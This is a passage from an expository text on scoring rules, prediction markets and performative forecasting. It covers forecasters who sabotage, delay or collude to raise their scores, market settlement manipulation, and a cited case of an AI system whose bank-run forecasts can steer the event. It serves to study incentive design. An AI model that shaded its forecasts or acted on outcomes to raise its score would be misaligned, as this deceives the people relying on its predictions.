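Because the curvature of G rewards learning, economists and computer scientists have asked which G rewards it best. The answers depend on what the principal wants and knows.

Li and colleagues look for the rule, with scores between 0 and 1, that maximizes a forecaster's expected gain from doing one piece of research. For a yes-or-no event, the best G is a V with its point at the forecaster's starting belief. If that belief is 50%, one such rule gives a point when the outcome the forecaster rated likelier happens. Bending the arms of the V slightly makes the rule strictly proper and barely reduces this gain. The test above gains 0.30 under the V, compared with 0.09 under the quadratic rule (the Brier score plus one, which also runs from 0 to 1). For a weaker test, which moves belief to 45% or 55%, the gains are 0.05 and 0.0025. But pushing the event's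 probability from 50% to 80% also gains 0.30 under the V, so the V strengthens the incentive to interfere as much as the incentive to learn.

The V works well only if the principal knows where to put its point. Suppose the forecaster starts at 70% and a test would move the forecast to 60% or 80%. If the V's point is at 50%, the test doesn't raise the forecaster's expected score, because both results lie on the same straight arm, but pushing the event's probability from 70% to 80% raises it by 0.10. Chen and Yu study a principal who knows only a set of possible situations, and they maximize the smallest gain from learning across that set. If the principal knows the starting belief but not the quality of the research, the V is still best. If the starting belief is also uncertain, they compute curves made of several straight pieces. In their simulations of this case, the V did worst, and the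 log score did best when the research was only weakly informative.

Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2020), in *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, minimize the error in the final forecast instead. Their forecaster must predict the next toss of a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, and can buy practice tosses at a fixed price each. The forecaster stops when another toss would cost more than it adds to the expected score. The value of a toss depends on how sharply G curves at the forecaster's current belief, so the shape of the whole curve determines how many tosses the forecaster buys for each bias. When tosses are cheap, the forecaster buys about the same number for every coin under the log score, but fewer for heavily biased coins under the quadratic rule.

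To compare symmetric rules fairly, Neyman and colleagues scale them so that a forecaster who knows the coin's bias earns 1 on average and one who knows nothing earns 0. As tosses become cheap, the average error under the log score is about 3% above the lowest achievable, compared with 10% for the quadratic rule and 17% for the spherical. The price of a toss matters more than the choice of rule, but its effect is also weak, since the price has to fall to a sixteenth to halve the error.

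These three papers assume a forecaster who cares only about the average payment. In *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, Liu and Saona (2026) consider one who also dislikes risk. In their example, a quadratic rule pays an analyst up to 100, and the analyst thinks a project is 75% likely to succeed. The honest report pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, for an average of 81.25, while a report of 50% pays 75 either way. A sufficiently cautious analyst will report 50%. Such an analyst also gains more from making success certain, which guarantees a payment of 100. The gain is worth 18.75 to an analyst who is indifferent to risk and up to 25 to a cautious one. For a known degree of risk aversion, Liu and Saona derive rules that restore the incentive to report honestly, and the best of them for rewarding research again has a kink at the starting belief.

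In all of this work, the forecaster can learn about the event but not change it. *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules* (Papireddygari and Waggoner, 2022) covers the case where the forecaster can do both and the principal wants both. In one example, a television company hires a producer who can pay for a study of viewers' tastes and then choose between two scripts. The company can't observe whether the producer does the study, and its payments depend only on whether the show is a hit. It offers a menu of contracts, each with one payment for a hit and another for a flop. The producer's choice reveals how likely they think a hit is, just as a stated probability would, so the menu is equivalent to a proper scoring rule. The company has to find a single convex curve, G, whose payments motivate the producer to do the study and choose the right script at the lowest cost to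 the company. If there were nothing to study, one contract would be enough and G would be a straight line, which can reward the producer for making a hit more likely but not for finding out how likely it is.

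## When the forecaster can act on the event

The television company hired its producer to make the show a hit as well as to judge its chances. More often, a principal wants only a forecast, but the best person to give it can also affect the event. For example, an engineer knows better than most people whether software will ship on time, partly because the engineer can delay it. Such a forecaster can change the true probability by acting, even if nobody else sees the forecast.

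### What a push is worth

If a forecaster has reported 80% and can't revise the report, the expected Brier score follows the straight line for 80%, which rises from −0.64 for an impossible event to −0.04 for a certain one. Each percentage point of true probability therefore adds 0.006, so a forecaster who raises the true probability from 80% to 90% gains 0.06. For any report r, the line rises by r² − (1 − r)² = 2r − 1.

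If the forecaster raises the event's probability from 80% to 90% and updates the report to match, the expected score rises from −0.16 to −0.09, a gain of 0.07. Leaving the report at 80% reduces that gain by only 0.01, the penalty for a report that is ten points too low, so the forecaster keeps most of the gain even though the forecast is now inaccurate. Under the log score, the same change in probability gains 0.139 with the old report and 0.175 with the updated one.

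A forecaster who plans to influence an event before reporting can still report honestly. If the planned action makes the true probability 90%, then 90% is both the honest report and the one with the highest expected score. Over many questions, about 90% of the events this forecaster rated at 90% would happen, so a principal who checked the record would find nothing wrong with it.

The order of reporting and acting does affect which way the forecaster wants to push. After a report above 50%, only an upward push raises the expected Brier score, and after a report below 50%, only a downward one does. A forecaster who has committed to 50% gains nothing from either. Before reporting, both directions are open. Moving the probability from p to p + x and then reporting accurately gains

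(2p − 1)x + x².

Because of the x² term, a large push gains the forecaster disproportionately more than a small one. Moving a toss-up to 60% gains 0.01, while making it certain gains 0.25, which is 25 times as much for a push five times as large.

### Sabotaging a product launch

A company asks an employee for the probability that a product will launch on time. She thinks it is 30%, so an honest report has an expected Brier score of −0.21. If she could make either outcome certain and report it, she would score 0, a gain of 0.21. To guarantee an on-time launch, she would need every other team to deliver, but to guarantee a late one, she may only need to delay a single bug fix. Sabotage is usually the easier way to get the same score. If she has already submitted 30% and can't change it, sabotage would raise her expected score by 0.12, while ensuring an on-time launch would lower it by 0.28.

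Whether she would sabotage the launch depends on how much a point is worth to her. If withholding the fix carries a 1% chance of losing a job she values at $50,000, the expected cost is $500, and sabotage is worthwhile only if a Brier point is worth more than about $2,400. She may also have other reasons to want the launch to succeed, such as a bonus for launching on time. If a point is worth $1,000, a $700 bonus would cancel the gain from sabotage, because she would give up a 30% chance of the bonus, worth $210. Small prizes in an office forecasting contest are therefore unlikely to cause much sabotage. The danger is greater when the rewards are large, the act is hard to trace and the forecaster has no other stake in the result.

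When a forecaster can choose how much to influence an event, that influence can grow faster than the stakes. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and raising its probability by x costs $1,000 times x², so ten percentage points cost $10 and thirty cost $90. If a Brier point is worth $100, the forecaster does best by raising the probability about two percentage points. The best increase is about nine percentage points at $300 and twenty at $500, and from $600 upwards the forecaster does best by making the event certain.

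A forecaster can sometimes improve their score just by waiting. *Predicting Your Own Effort* (Bacon, Chen and colleagues, 2012) studies software teams in which a worker tells a manager how long a task is likely to take, the manager submits a prediction, and the worker then does the task. The worker can't go faster than their best effort, but can slow down or pretend that finished work is unfinished. If the score is minus the squared gap between the predicted and actual number of days, a worker who is predicted to take ten days but finishes in seven would score −9 by reporting it immediately and 0 by waiting three more days.

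### Rules that never reward harm to the principal

In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) say that a market on whether a terrorist attack will happen might encourage terrorism, and that a company's internal market on a product release might encourage sabotage. The terrorism example resembles the Policy Analysis Market, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA that failed in 2003 after the media caricatured it as "terrorism futures". In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) point out that the DARPA market would not have let traders bet on where or when attacks would occur.

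Shi and colleagues call a mechanism principal-aligned if it gives forecasters no incentive to take actions that are bad for the principal. Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) describes their model as one in which experts make their forecasts, can then act to change the probabilities, and care only about what the mechanism pays them. The principal prefers some outcomes to others, but *Designing Markets for Daily Deals* (2013) notes that the principal only observes the result and makes the payments.

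Suppose the principal wants a yes-or-no event to happen. Once the forecaster has reported r, changing the event's probability moves the expected score along the straight line that touches G at r, so lowering the probability raises the score only if that line slopes downwards. Alignment therefore requires that no such line slopes downwards, which means that G must never fall as the event becomes more likely. The same condition covers a forecaster who acts before reporting, because the expected score then moves along G itself.

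The Brier score fails this test for every report below 50%. The steepest downward line is for a report of 0% and falls by one point, so a one-point bonus for the event, which produces the q² rule, is the smallest that works for every forecaster. With a bonus of 0.7 points, the employee who gave the launch a 30% chance would gain nothing by wrecking it, but a colleague who gave it a 10% chance would still gain 0.02.

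With three or more outcomes, the condition concerns the principal's expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average of the outcomes' values to the principal. If the forecaster could bring about any distribution, G would have to depend only on this expected utility and never fall as it rises. If two distributions were equally good for the principal but had different values of G, the forecaster could gain by moving from the one with lower G towards the one with higher G, even if this slightly reduced the principal's utility.

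This requirement limits what the principal can learn. If two distributions are equally good for the principal, any mixture of them is equally good too, so G must be constant on the segment between them. A strictly convex function is not constant on any segment. An aligned rule can therefore give the forecaster a strict incentive to report the principal's expected utility honestly, but not the whole distribution. For example, if launching on time and launching a week early are worth the same to the company, the rule can't give the employee a strict incentive to report honestly which is more likely.

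A principal who knows what the forecaster can and cannot do may be able to impose weaker requirements on the scoring rule. Shi and colleagues extend their characterization to forecasters with limited actions, and to cases where the principal's utility is uncertain. Bacon and colleagues consider a worker whose only harmful action is delay. If t is the actual time and p is the predicted time, both in days, the squared-error score is −t² + 2tp − p². If no task can take more than twenty days, the company can replace −t² with −40t. Like the bonus for rain, this change leaves the best prediction the same (here, the expected time), but the score now falls with every day of delay. If the worker predicts ten days, finishing on day seven scores −240 and waiting until day ten scores −300.

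Bacon and colleagues also have to stop the worker and the manager from colluding. In one faulty scheme, the manager receives the squared-error score and the worker receives twice the predicted time minus the actual time. The two could agree to predict twenty days for a ten-day task and have the worker take twenty. The manager would get a perfect score, and the worker would get 20 points instead of 10. To prevent this, both people's scores must reward predicting the expected time, and neither the worker's score nor the pair's combined score may ever increase when the task takes longer.

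### When the score is relative to a benchmark

When the Brier score is measured relative to a fixed reference forecast m, an accurate forecast of q has an expected score of (q − m)², as shown in the discussion of one-sided rules. A forecaster who can influence the event therefore gains most by causing the outcome that is less likely under m.

If everyone agrees that an event is 90% likely, a forecaster gains 0.09 under the plain Brier score by either making it certain or preventing it. If the score is relative to a reference forecast of 90%, making the event certain gains 0.01, while preventing it gains 0.81. The forecaster then scores highest by guaranteeing the outcome that the reference rated less likely.

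A bet pays differently from a scoring rule. In a typical prediction market, a share pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, and its price serves as the market's estimate of the event's probability. If the true probability is q, someone who buys a share at price m has an expected profit of q − m, which is linear in q rather than convex. A trader who buys at the correct price therefore expects no profit, whether the event is a toss-up or nearly certain. But a trader who holds shares gains from anything that makes the event more likely, and may be able to buy a very large number of them.

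The table shows the gain from making an outcome certain when all estimates, including the reference and the market price, start out correct. The last two columns assume that the trader first bets $100 on the outcome they intend to cause, without moving the price.

| Starting probability | Plain Brier, causing or preventing | Relative Brier, causing | Relative Brier, preventing | $100 bet, causing | $100 bet, preventing |
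|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.9801 | 0.0001 | $9,900 | $1 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.01 | $900 | $11 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | $100 | $100 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.81 | $11 | $900 |

A plain Brier score gives a forecaster little reason to cause a one-in-a-hundred event, but a relative score or a bet gives a strong one. *Futarchy*, an Alignment Forum post about Robin Hanson's proposal to let prediction markets make government decisions, uses the term "entropy-market problem" for the way these markets reward causing rare events in proportion to their rareness.

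The gain depends on the reference staying where it was. If other traders discover the plan in time, they move the price towards the new probability, which reduces the planner's profit. For the same reason, a forecaster scored against an equally informed rival gains nothing by changing the event. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson) proposes a zero-sum competition based on this idea.

Hanson's market scoring rule, introduced in 2003, applies relative scoring to a whole group. The market starts with an estimate, and each trader in turn may change it. A trader who changes the estimate from m to r receives the score for r minus the score for m, so the previous trader's report becomes the benchmark. Under the Brier score, a trader who raises the estimate from 50% to 75% gains 0.1875 points if the event happens and loses 0.3125 if it doesn't. If a point is worth a dollar, this is the same as buying half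 a share at an average price of 62.5 cents per share, where a full share pays a dollar if the event happens. The trader then has a reason to help bring about the event, and someone who lowered the estimate would have a reason to prevent it.

### The cost of aligning many forecasters

Boutilier explains that a market scoring rule is cheap for the principal because each trader pays off the one before. The intermediate scores cancel, so the principal pays only the difference between the final score and the starting one. If the market uses the Brier score and starts at 50%, the principal never pays more than 0.25 points, however many people trade.

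This saving disappears if nobody is allowed to profit from harming the principal. Shi and colleagues prove that with n forecasters, any principal-aligned mechanism must, in the worst case, pay on the order of n times as much as a mechanism that isn't aligned. They find a similar result when the principal's utility is uncertain or the forecasters' actions are limited.

A bonus can remove a trader's stake in the event failing, but the principal then pays each trader separately again. Under the Brier version, a trader who lowers the estimate from m to r gains 2(m − r) more if the event fails than if it happens. Since r could be as low as 0, the smallest bonus that always removes this stake is 2m, paid if the event happens. The principal can recover some of the money with an entry fee of m², which is known in advance and so doesn't affect the trader's choices. The original payment plus the bonus,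 minus the fee, is exactly the payment under the q² rule. Each trader who correctly reports that the launch is certain therefore receives one point, so the total payment grows in proportion to the number of traders.

In the original market, pessimists' stakes in failure partly offset optimists' stakes in success. An aligned mechanism can't save money this way because it can't give anyone a stake in failure. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, reach the related conclusion that a mechanism for experts who advise on a decision should not let them "short-sell" shares in the principal's project. The principal could still save money by paying less per point, but that would weaken the incentive to research the question. Asking fewer people would also reduce spending, but the principal would lose what the others know.

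### Traders who help decide the outcome

In *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007) model employees who disagree about whether a project will finish on time, bet accordingly, and can work to change its chance of doing so. Optimists try to speed the project up and pessimists try to delay it. Their efforts partly cancel out, so some of the effort is wasted.

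In an example with two equally cautious traders, the bets on balance make the outcome less certain, whereas a single forecaster paid by the Brier score would try to make it more certain. The traders' combined efforts raise the event's probability when the market price is below 50% and lower it when the price is above 50%. This is because the same effort changes a probability near 50% more than one near 0 or 100%, so the trader whose belief is closer to 50% pushes harder. The price still reflects all the traders' information and the effects of their interference, though Ottaviani and Sørensen expect that it would not under other assumptions about how traders respond to risk.

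Collusion becomes possible when traders can anticipate one another. In *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*, Chakraborty and Das (2014) introduced a model with two people, Alice and Bob. They developed it further in *Trading On A Rigged Game*. Alice and Bob each have some private information and cast a vote of 0 or 1, and the market pays according to the average vote. Alice trades first under a market scoring rule that starts at 50%. Bob may trade after her, and if he doesn't, he votes according to his information. Chakraborty and Das compare the setup to Augur, a prediction platform whose reporters vote on what happened and can also bet on the result.

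If Alice raises the price, she does best by voting 1, whatever Bob does. Bob can therefore work out her vote from her trade, and he can make the average vote 1 by agreeing with her or 0.5 by disagreeing. Under the quadratic rule, his profit is the squared distance between her price and the outcome he creates. If she raises the price to 90%, agreeing earns him 0.01 and disagreeing earns him 0.16, so he would vote against her. At 75%, both options earn him 0.0625. In a collusive equilibrium, Alice stops at 75%, and Bob takes the price to 100% and votes with her. She gets three quarters of the total profit. Under the log score, she stops at 80% and gets about 68%.

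Neither vote then depends directly on what the voter privately knows, and the final price is perfectly accurate. Under the quadratic rule, if Alice thinks there is a 75% chance that Bob's information favours a vote of 1, they collude whenever the probability that Bob trades is above about 5%. Below that probability, Alice reports her real estimate of the average vote. The model exaggerates the problem for large groups because its two voters control the whole result and face no penalty for voting dishonestly. More generally, an accurate market price is not evidence that the traders did not influence the event.

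### Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin bets

Much of the research on manipulating prediction markets concerns trades that change prices without necessarily changing outcomes. Rasooly and Rozzi, for example, randomly moved prices up or down by five percentage points, or left them alone, in 817 markets on Manifold. They could still detect the effect 60 days later.

Traders can interfere more directly when a contract depends on the price of a financial asset, because they can move the price by buying or selling the asset. On February 12, 2026, the prediction market Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin is higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, compared trading on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, before and after the launch. After the launch, the imbalance between buying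 and selling in the last ten seconds of each window was about 50% larger. When the bet was close to even, so that a small price move could decide it, the increase was about 3.9 times as large as in other windows.

Dai and colleagues classified the tenth of windows with the most unusual late trading, about 1,600 in all, as manipulated. In ordinary windows, a side that the market rated at 90% or more just before the end lost only 1% of the time. When a late push in a manipulated window went against such a side, that side lost 34% of the time. News could also cause a burst of trading and an upset, but it should move the price permanently, and in the nearly even windows about a quarter of the late price movement reversed within ten seconds. Hedging by professional traders also fits the pattern poorly, because a bet that is almost decided leaves little to hedge, and a hedger would build up a position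 gradually rather than in the final seconds.

Dai and colleagues identified 821 of roughly 243,000 accounts as likely manipulators. These accounts made $8.2 million in the manipulated windows and broke even in the rest, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the manipulated windows. This part of the evidence is weaker because the researchers picked out the accounts by their profits, so some of the owners may have been lucky, and they couldn't observe what the owners intended.

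How much a trader can achieve by pushing the price depends on the contract's length and how it settles. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract used the same settlement rule as the five-minute contract, but late trading around its close rose by only about 7%, with no detectable effect on the price. In August 2026, Polymarket began settling the five-minute contract on an average price, and from August 14 that average covered the final 60 seconds. A push in the last ten seconds now moves the settlement price only a sixth as much as before.

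Using the same method on the 79 days before the change, Dai and colleagues identified 921 accounts that had made $7.4 million in manipulated windows. In the 79 days after it, those accounts made $8,000. Their profits would probably have fallen somewhat anyway, because accounts chosen for their past winnings tend to win less later. But the late pushes also stopped working. Those against the favoured side succeeded no more often than upsets occurred in ordinary windows.

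## When publishing the forecast changes the event

The Polymarket traders had to buy or sell Bitcoin to change the outcome of their bets, but a forecaster whose readers act on the forecast may only need to publish a number. If a central bank forecasts high inflation, for example, people may rush to buy goods before prices rise, and their spending pushes prices up. When people react to the forecast, the true probability, q, changes with the report, r, and the usual argument for honest reporting fails. Computer scientists call such forecasts performative.

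### Forecasts that stay accurate after people react

An influence function f gives the true probability of the event, f(r), once the forecaster has reported r. If nobody reacts to the forecast, f is constant and the usual argument applies. A report is self-consistent if f(r) = r, meaning that it is still accurate after people have reacted to it. These reports are the fixed points of f, where its graph meets the diagonal.

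Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money, so a higher forecast generally makes a run more likely. The influence function in the example is

f(r) = r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9).

The last term is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so those three forecasts are self-consistent. Publishing 30% would lead to a true probability of 24.6%, and publishing 75% would lead to 77.2%. The 60% forecast is a tipping point, because a newspaper that started at 59% and kept revising its forecast to match the resulting probability would end up at 10%, while one that started at 61% would end up at 90%.

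An honest report of 60% has an expected Brier score of −0.24, while honest reports of 10% and 90% both have −0.09. The forecaster therefore has a reason to avoid 60%, but no reason to prefer 10%, where the bank is probably safe, to 90%, where it will probably suffer a run. Under the one-sided q² rule, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% score 0.01, 0.36 and 0.81, so the newspaper would in effect be rewarding its forecaster for starting a run. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under any strictly proper rule, a self-consistent forecast that lies between two others always scores lower than at least one of them. This follows from the convexity of G, the best attainable score.

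Under the Brier score, however, the forecaster can do better than any of the three. Reporting that a run is certain raises its true probability to 94.6% and gives an expected score of −0.054. The forecast is 5.4 percentage points too high, but this error lowers the expected score by only 0.003, much less than the forecaster gains from the extra certainty.

A forecast can be self-consistent without causing anything, as "The sun will rise tomorrow" is, because the sunrise doesn't depend on forecasts. People usually reserve the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a forecast that comes true because someone made it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the example of Moore's Law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a roadmap for the industry. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies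 knew they would fall behind if they didn't match its pace. Such a forecast can be useful because it helps companies coordinate. The same report argues that optimistic forecasts of artificial general intelligence attract funding and talent, which may bring it sooner.

### Forecasts that defeat themselves

Publishing a forecast can also make it wrong. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases is above 50%. Cases always stay low with distancing and always rise without it. Any forecast above 50% therefore makes the true probability 0%, and any forecast of 50% or less makes it 100%, so no forecast is accurate.

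A forecaster can still maximize the Brier score in this situation by reporting exactly 50%, which scores −0.25. The forecaster knows that cases will rise after a 50% report, but reporting 51% would trigger distancing and lower the score to −0.26. Reporting 49% would lower it by the same amount.

No accurate forecast exists here because the officials' response jumps at 50%. If f has no jumps, a yes-or-no event always has at least one self-consistent forecast. The curve starts on or above the diagonal at a report of 0% and ends on or below it at a report of 100%, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to any finite number of outcomes. If any change in the report also moves the true probabilities by at most a fixed fraction of that change, with the fraction less than one, exactly one forecast is self-consistent. Economists considered the problem long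 before machine-learning researchers did. Boeken and colleagues cite *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), and a 1954 paper by Herbert Simon.

Even when an accurate forecast exists, it may be of little use. Suppose the chance of distancing rises steadily from zero at a forecast of 49% to certainty at 51%. The only self-consistent forecast is then 50%, so a forecaster who wanted to be accurate would have to publish 50% in every outbreak of this kind. Forecasters can avoid the problem by forecasting only a short time ahead. Boeken and colleagues cite a Covid-19 forecasting project that did this because policy changes not yet known would have little effect on the next few weeks. Forecasters can also give a separate forecast for each policy the officials might choose.

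Elections may produce milder versions of the same effect. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) argues that when a prediction market strongly favours one side, that side's supporters may become complacent while the other side's supporters mobilize. It offers the Brexit referendum and the 2016 US presidential election as suggestive cases, but acknowledges that many other factors contributed to both results. Such cases are weak evidence, because events correctly given an 85% chance still fail to happen 15% of the time. To show that a forecast defeated itself, researchers would need to know how people would have voted without it.

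### How the best report differs from the truth

For a true probability q, the expected score of a report r is G(r) + G′(r)(q − r), where G′ is the slope of G. When the report influences the event, q becomes f(r), and the expected score is

G(r) + G′(r)(f(r) − r).

Differentiating this with respect to r gives

G″(r)(f(r) − r) + f′(r)G′(r),

where G″ measures how sharply G curves and f′ is the slope of f. The first part is the usual incentive to be accurate, and the second is the incentive to change the event. If the best report lies strictly between 0 and 100%, the two parts must cancel, so

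r − f(r) = f′(r) × G′(r) / G″(r).

The left side is the error in the best report. On the right, f′(r) is how many percentage points the true probability moves when the report moves by one. G′(r) is the forecaster's stake in the event, the score if it happens minus the score if it doesn't. G″(r) determines how quickly the penalty for inaccuracy grows. The error is therefore large when the public is responsive and the forecaster has a lot at stake, and small when the penalty grows quickly.

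At a self-consistent forecast, the incentive to be accurate is zero because a very small error barely lowers the expected score. Under the Brier score, for example, an error of one percentage point lowers it by only 0.0001 points. But the gain from influencing the event is roughly proportional to the change in the event's probability, even when that change is very small. The forecaster can therefore gain by moving at least slightly away from the self-consistent forecast, unless f′ or G′ is zero there.

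Under the Brier score, a forecaster who reports more than 50% scores better if the event happens. If people react to a higher forecast in ways that make the event more likely, such a forecaster's best expected score comes from reporting a number above the event's probability after publication, or below it if those reactions make the event less likely.

For the Brier score, G′(r) is 2r − 1 and G″(r) is 2, so the condition becomes r − f(r) = f′(r)(r − 0.5). Suppose the influence function is

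f(r) = 0.7 + a(r − 0.7).

A forecast of 70% is self-consistent, and each percentage point the report moves away from it moves the true probability by a points in the same direction. If a is below 1, no other forecast is self-consistent. The report with the best expected score is (0.7 − 1.2a)/(1 − 2a).

If a is 0.2, the best report is 76.7% and the true probability is 71.3%. The expected score is −0.207, only slightly better than the −0.21 for an honest 70%. The best report reaches 100% when a is 0.375 and stays there for larger values. If a is 0.6, the forecaster reports 100%, the true probability is 88%, and the expected score is −0.12.

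The table compares the Brier score with the log score, for which the same condition has to be solved numerically.

| Influence, a | Best report, Brier score | True probability | Expected Brier score | Best report, log score | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 72.5% | 70.3% | −0.209 | 72.1% | 70.2% |
| 0.2 | 76.7% | 71.3% | −0.207 | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| 0.3 | 85% | 74.5% | −0.201 | 79.5% | 72.8% |
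| 0.6 | 100% | 88% | −0.12 | 93.8% | 84.3% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 97% | −0.03 | 99.3% | 96.4% |

Under the log score, the forecaster exaggerates less than under the Brier score and never reports 100% unless the event is certain, because a mistaken 100% scores minus infinity. Under either rule, the error first grows with the forecaster's influence, a, and then shrinks. The Brier error peaks at almost 19 percentage points when a is 0.375. It falls to 3 points when a is 0.9 because the event then largely follows the forecast, so the most influential forecasters may look quite accurate.

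When a is 0.6, only 88% of the events that the forecaster called certain would happen, so a principal with a long record of forecasts could notice the exaggeration. But if the principal published this finding, readers might discount the forecasts, which would change f.

### When an honest report is still the best one

An honest report is sometimes still the best one. In the example above, if the self-consistent forecast is 50% instead of 70%, a forecaster who reports it gets the same score whether or not the event happens, because G′(0.5) is zero under the Brier score. For any a up to 0.5, the honest 50% is then the best report. But if a is 0.6, reporting 100% raises the true probability to 80% and scores −0.2 on average, while reporting 50% scores −0.25.

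Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper rule avoids this problem. For every such rule and every probability strictly between 0 and 100%, they construct an influence function for which that probability is the only self-consistent forecast but another report scores higher. They start with f(r) = r, so every forecast is accurate and more extreme forecasts score higher. They then add a slight pull towards the chosen probability, which makes it the only self-consistent forecast. If the pull is weak enough, a more extreme report still scores higher, even though it's slightly inaccurate.

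They also show that such cases are typical. Suppose someone draws f at random from a family of smooth functions in which no particular combination of value and slope has a positive probability. If the scoring rule is also smooth and strictly proper, the probability that the best report is both honest and strictly between 0 and 100% is zero. Such a report would require f′ or G′ to be exactly zero at a self-consistent forecast, and a random smooth curve almost never meets such a condition. With more than two outcomes, the condition on f is slightly more general.

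The result doesn't cover a forecaster with no influence, for whom f′ is zero everywhere. It also allows the best report to be an honest 0% or 100%. It doesn't give the size of the error, which may be tiny.

If f and G are smooth and the event has two possible outcomes, the error in the best report is at most the steepest slope of f times the largest value of G′/G″, ignoring signs. That ratio is at most 0.5 under the Brier score and about 0.22 under the log score. If a one-point change in the report never moves the true probability by more than 0.2 points, the best report is off by at most 10 percentage points under the Brier score and about 4.5 under the log score. The error reaches the Brier limit when, for example, the self-consistent forecast is 87.5% and a is 0.2. The forecaster then does best by reporting 100%, and the true probability is 90%.

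### Making the error smaller

For a yes-or-no event, a principal can make the error as small as they like by choosing a rule with a small enough G′/G″. Oesterheld and colleagues use exponential rules, in which G′(r) is e^(Kr) for a large K. G″(r) is then K times G′(r), so the error is at most the steepest slope of f divided by K. In the example with a self-consistent forecast of 70% and a equal to 0.2, if K is 20, the best report is 71.25%, and the true probability once that report is published is 70.25%.

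The drawback is that the penalty for a small error varies enormously with the probability, because it is proportional to G″, which is also exponential. With K at 20, the penalty for a given small error is about 28 times as large near 67% as near 50%, and almost nine million times as large near 90% as near 10%. Reducing the error from one percentage point to a tenth of a point requires a K of 200, which makes the penalty near 67% about 300 trillion times the penalty near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues note that it would be unrealistic to pay a human expert millions of dollars near one probability and a few cents near another. An AI model trained with such a rule might predict much less accurately in the range where the penalties are small.

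Switching to another scoring rule doesn't avoid this. To keep G′/G″ small, the slope of G must grow quickly relative to its current size, like a debt under compound interest. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for a given limit on the forecaster's influence, the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. This is true even if the principal only cares about probabilities between, say, 25% and 75%.

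Exponential rules also leave the forecaster preferring some self-consistent forecasts to others. In the bank-run example, a forecaster scored by a rule with a slope of e^(Kr) would prefer the forecast of 90%. The newspaper could reverse the rule so that the forecaster preferred 10%, but it would have to know in advance that it wanted to prevent a run.

With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small if the principal knows only an upper limit on the forecaster's influence. For small amounts of influence, the smallest error any rule can guarantee is at least proportional to that limit.

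A third outcome restricts how small the error can be. With three outcomes, the possible forecasts form a triangle, and contour lines on it connect forecasts with the same value of G. To keep the error small, G must curve sharply compared with its slope in every direction, including along a contour. This requires each contour to bend as tightly as a circle whose radius is the permitted error divided by the limit on influence. If the permitted error is small, contours that bend so tightly can't cover the triangle. With two outcomes, the possible forecasts lie on a line, so there are no contour lines and this restriction doesn't apply.

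### Errors in simulated forecasts

To estimate how large the errors might be, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts of events with five possible outcomes, scored by the quadratic rule. For each outcome, they drew a random distribution over all five. The true distribution was the average of these five distributions, weighted by the probabilities in the forecast. They generated 1,000 influence functions this way and found the best report for 948 of them. They abandoned the other 52 because each took more than two minutes.

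The best report was on average 0.100 away from the true distribution. The median distance was 0.076, and the middle half of the distances lay between 0.042 and 0.138. These are straight-line distances in five dimensions, so moving about seven percentage points of probability from one outcome to another is a distance of 0.1. The best reports were further from the self-consistent forecasts, 0.152 on average, because the forecasts also changed the true distribution.

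The error correlated more strongly with the self-consistent forecast's distance from an even distribution (0.41) than with how strongly the report could influence the event (0.31). This fits the formula for the best report, since the forecaster has little to gain from influencing the event near the low point of G.

The simulation shows that substantial errors occur even when the examples aren't carefully chosen. But it doesn't estimate how far real forecasters would exaggerate, because few forecasts influence events as strongly as they do under these random functions. It also assumes that the forecaster knows f exactly.

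### Audits and penalties

The principal might instead punish forecasters who misreport. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) studied whether this works in two models of influence. In the drift model, the event's probability moves part of the way towards the forecast, as in the example with a self-consistent forecast of 70%. In the reversion model, a more extreme forecast pulls the probability closer to 50%, as when voters stay at home because their candidate seems certain to win.

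In the drift model, a forecaster scored by a standard proper rule reports too high a probability for events with more than a 50% chance and too low a probability for those with less. In the reversion model, these errors are reversed. Suppose an event in the reversion model originally has an 80% chance. Reporting 80% would reduce the true probability to 69.2%. The best report under the Brier score is more cautious, about 68%, and keeps the event more certain, at about 76%.

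Chan counts a report as honest if it matches the probability before the forecast, which is 80% in this example. The self-consistent forecast is about 73%. The best report is too low by either standard, but a principal would be asking for a different number depending on the standard. A reader who relied on the "honest" 80% would be wrong by almost 11 percentage points.

Chan adds an audit, which the forecaster is more likely to fail the further the report is from the original probability. Failing brings a fixed penalty. Under the symmetric rules that Chan studies, no penalty is large enough to make reporting the original probability the best choice, unless that probability is 0%, 50% or 100%. In the drift model with an original probability of 70% and an influence of 0.2, the best report under the Brier score is 76.7% without an audit. If the chance of failing the audit is the square of the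 report's distance from the original probability, the best report falls to 72.5% with a penalty of one point and 70.4% with a penalty of ten points. Even with a penalty of 100 points, it is slightly above 70%.

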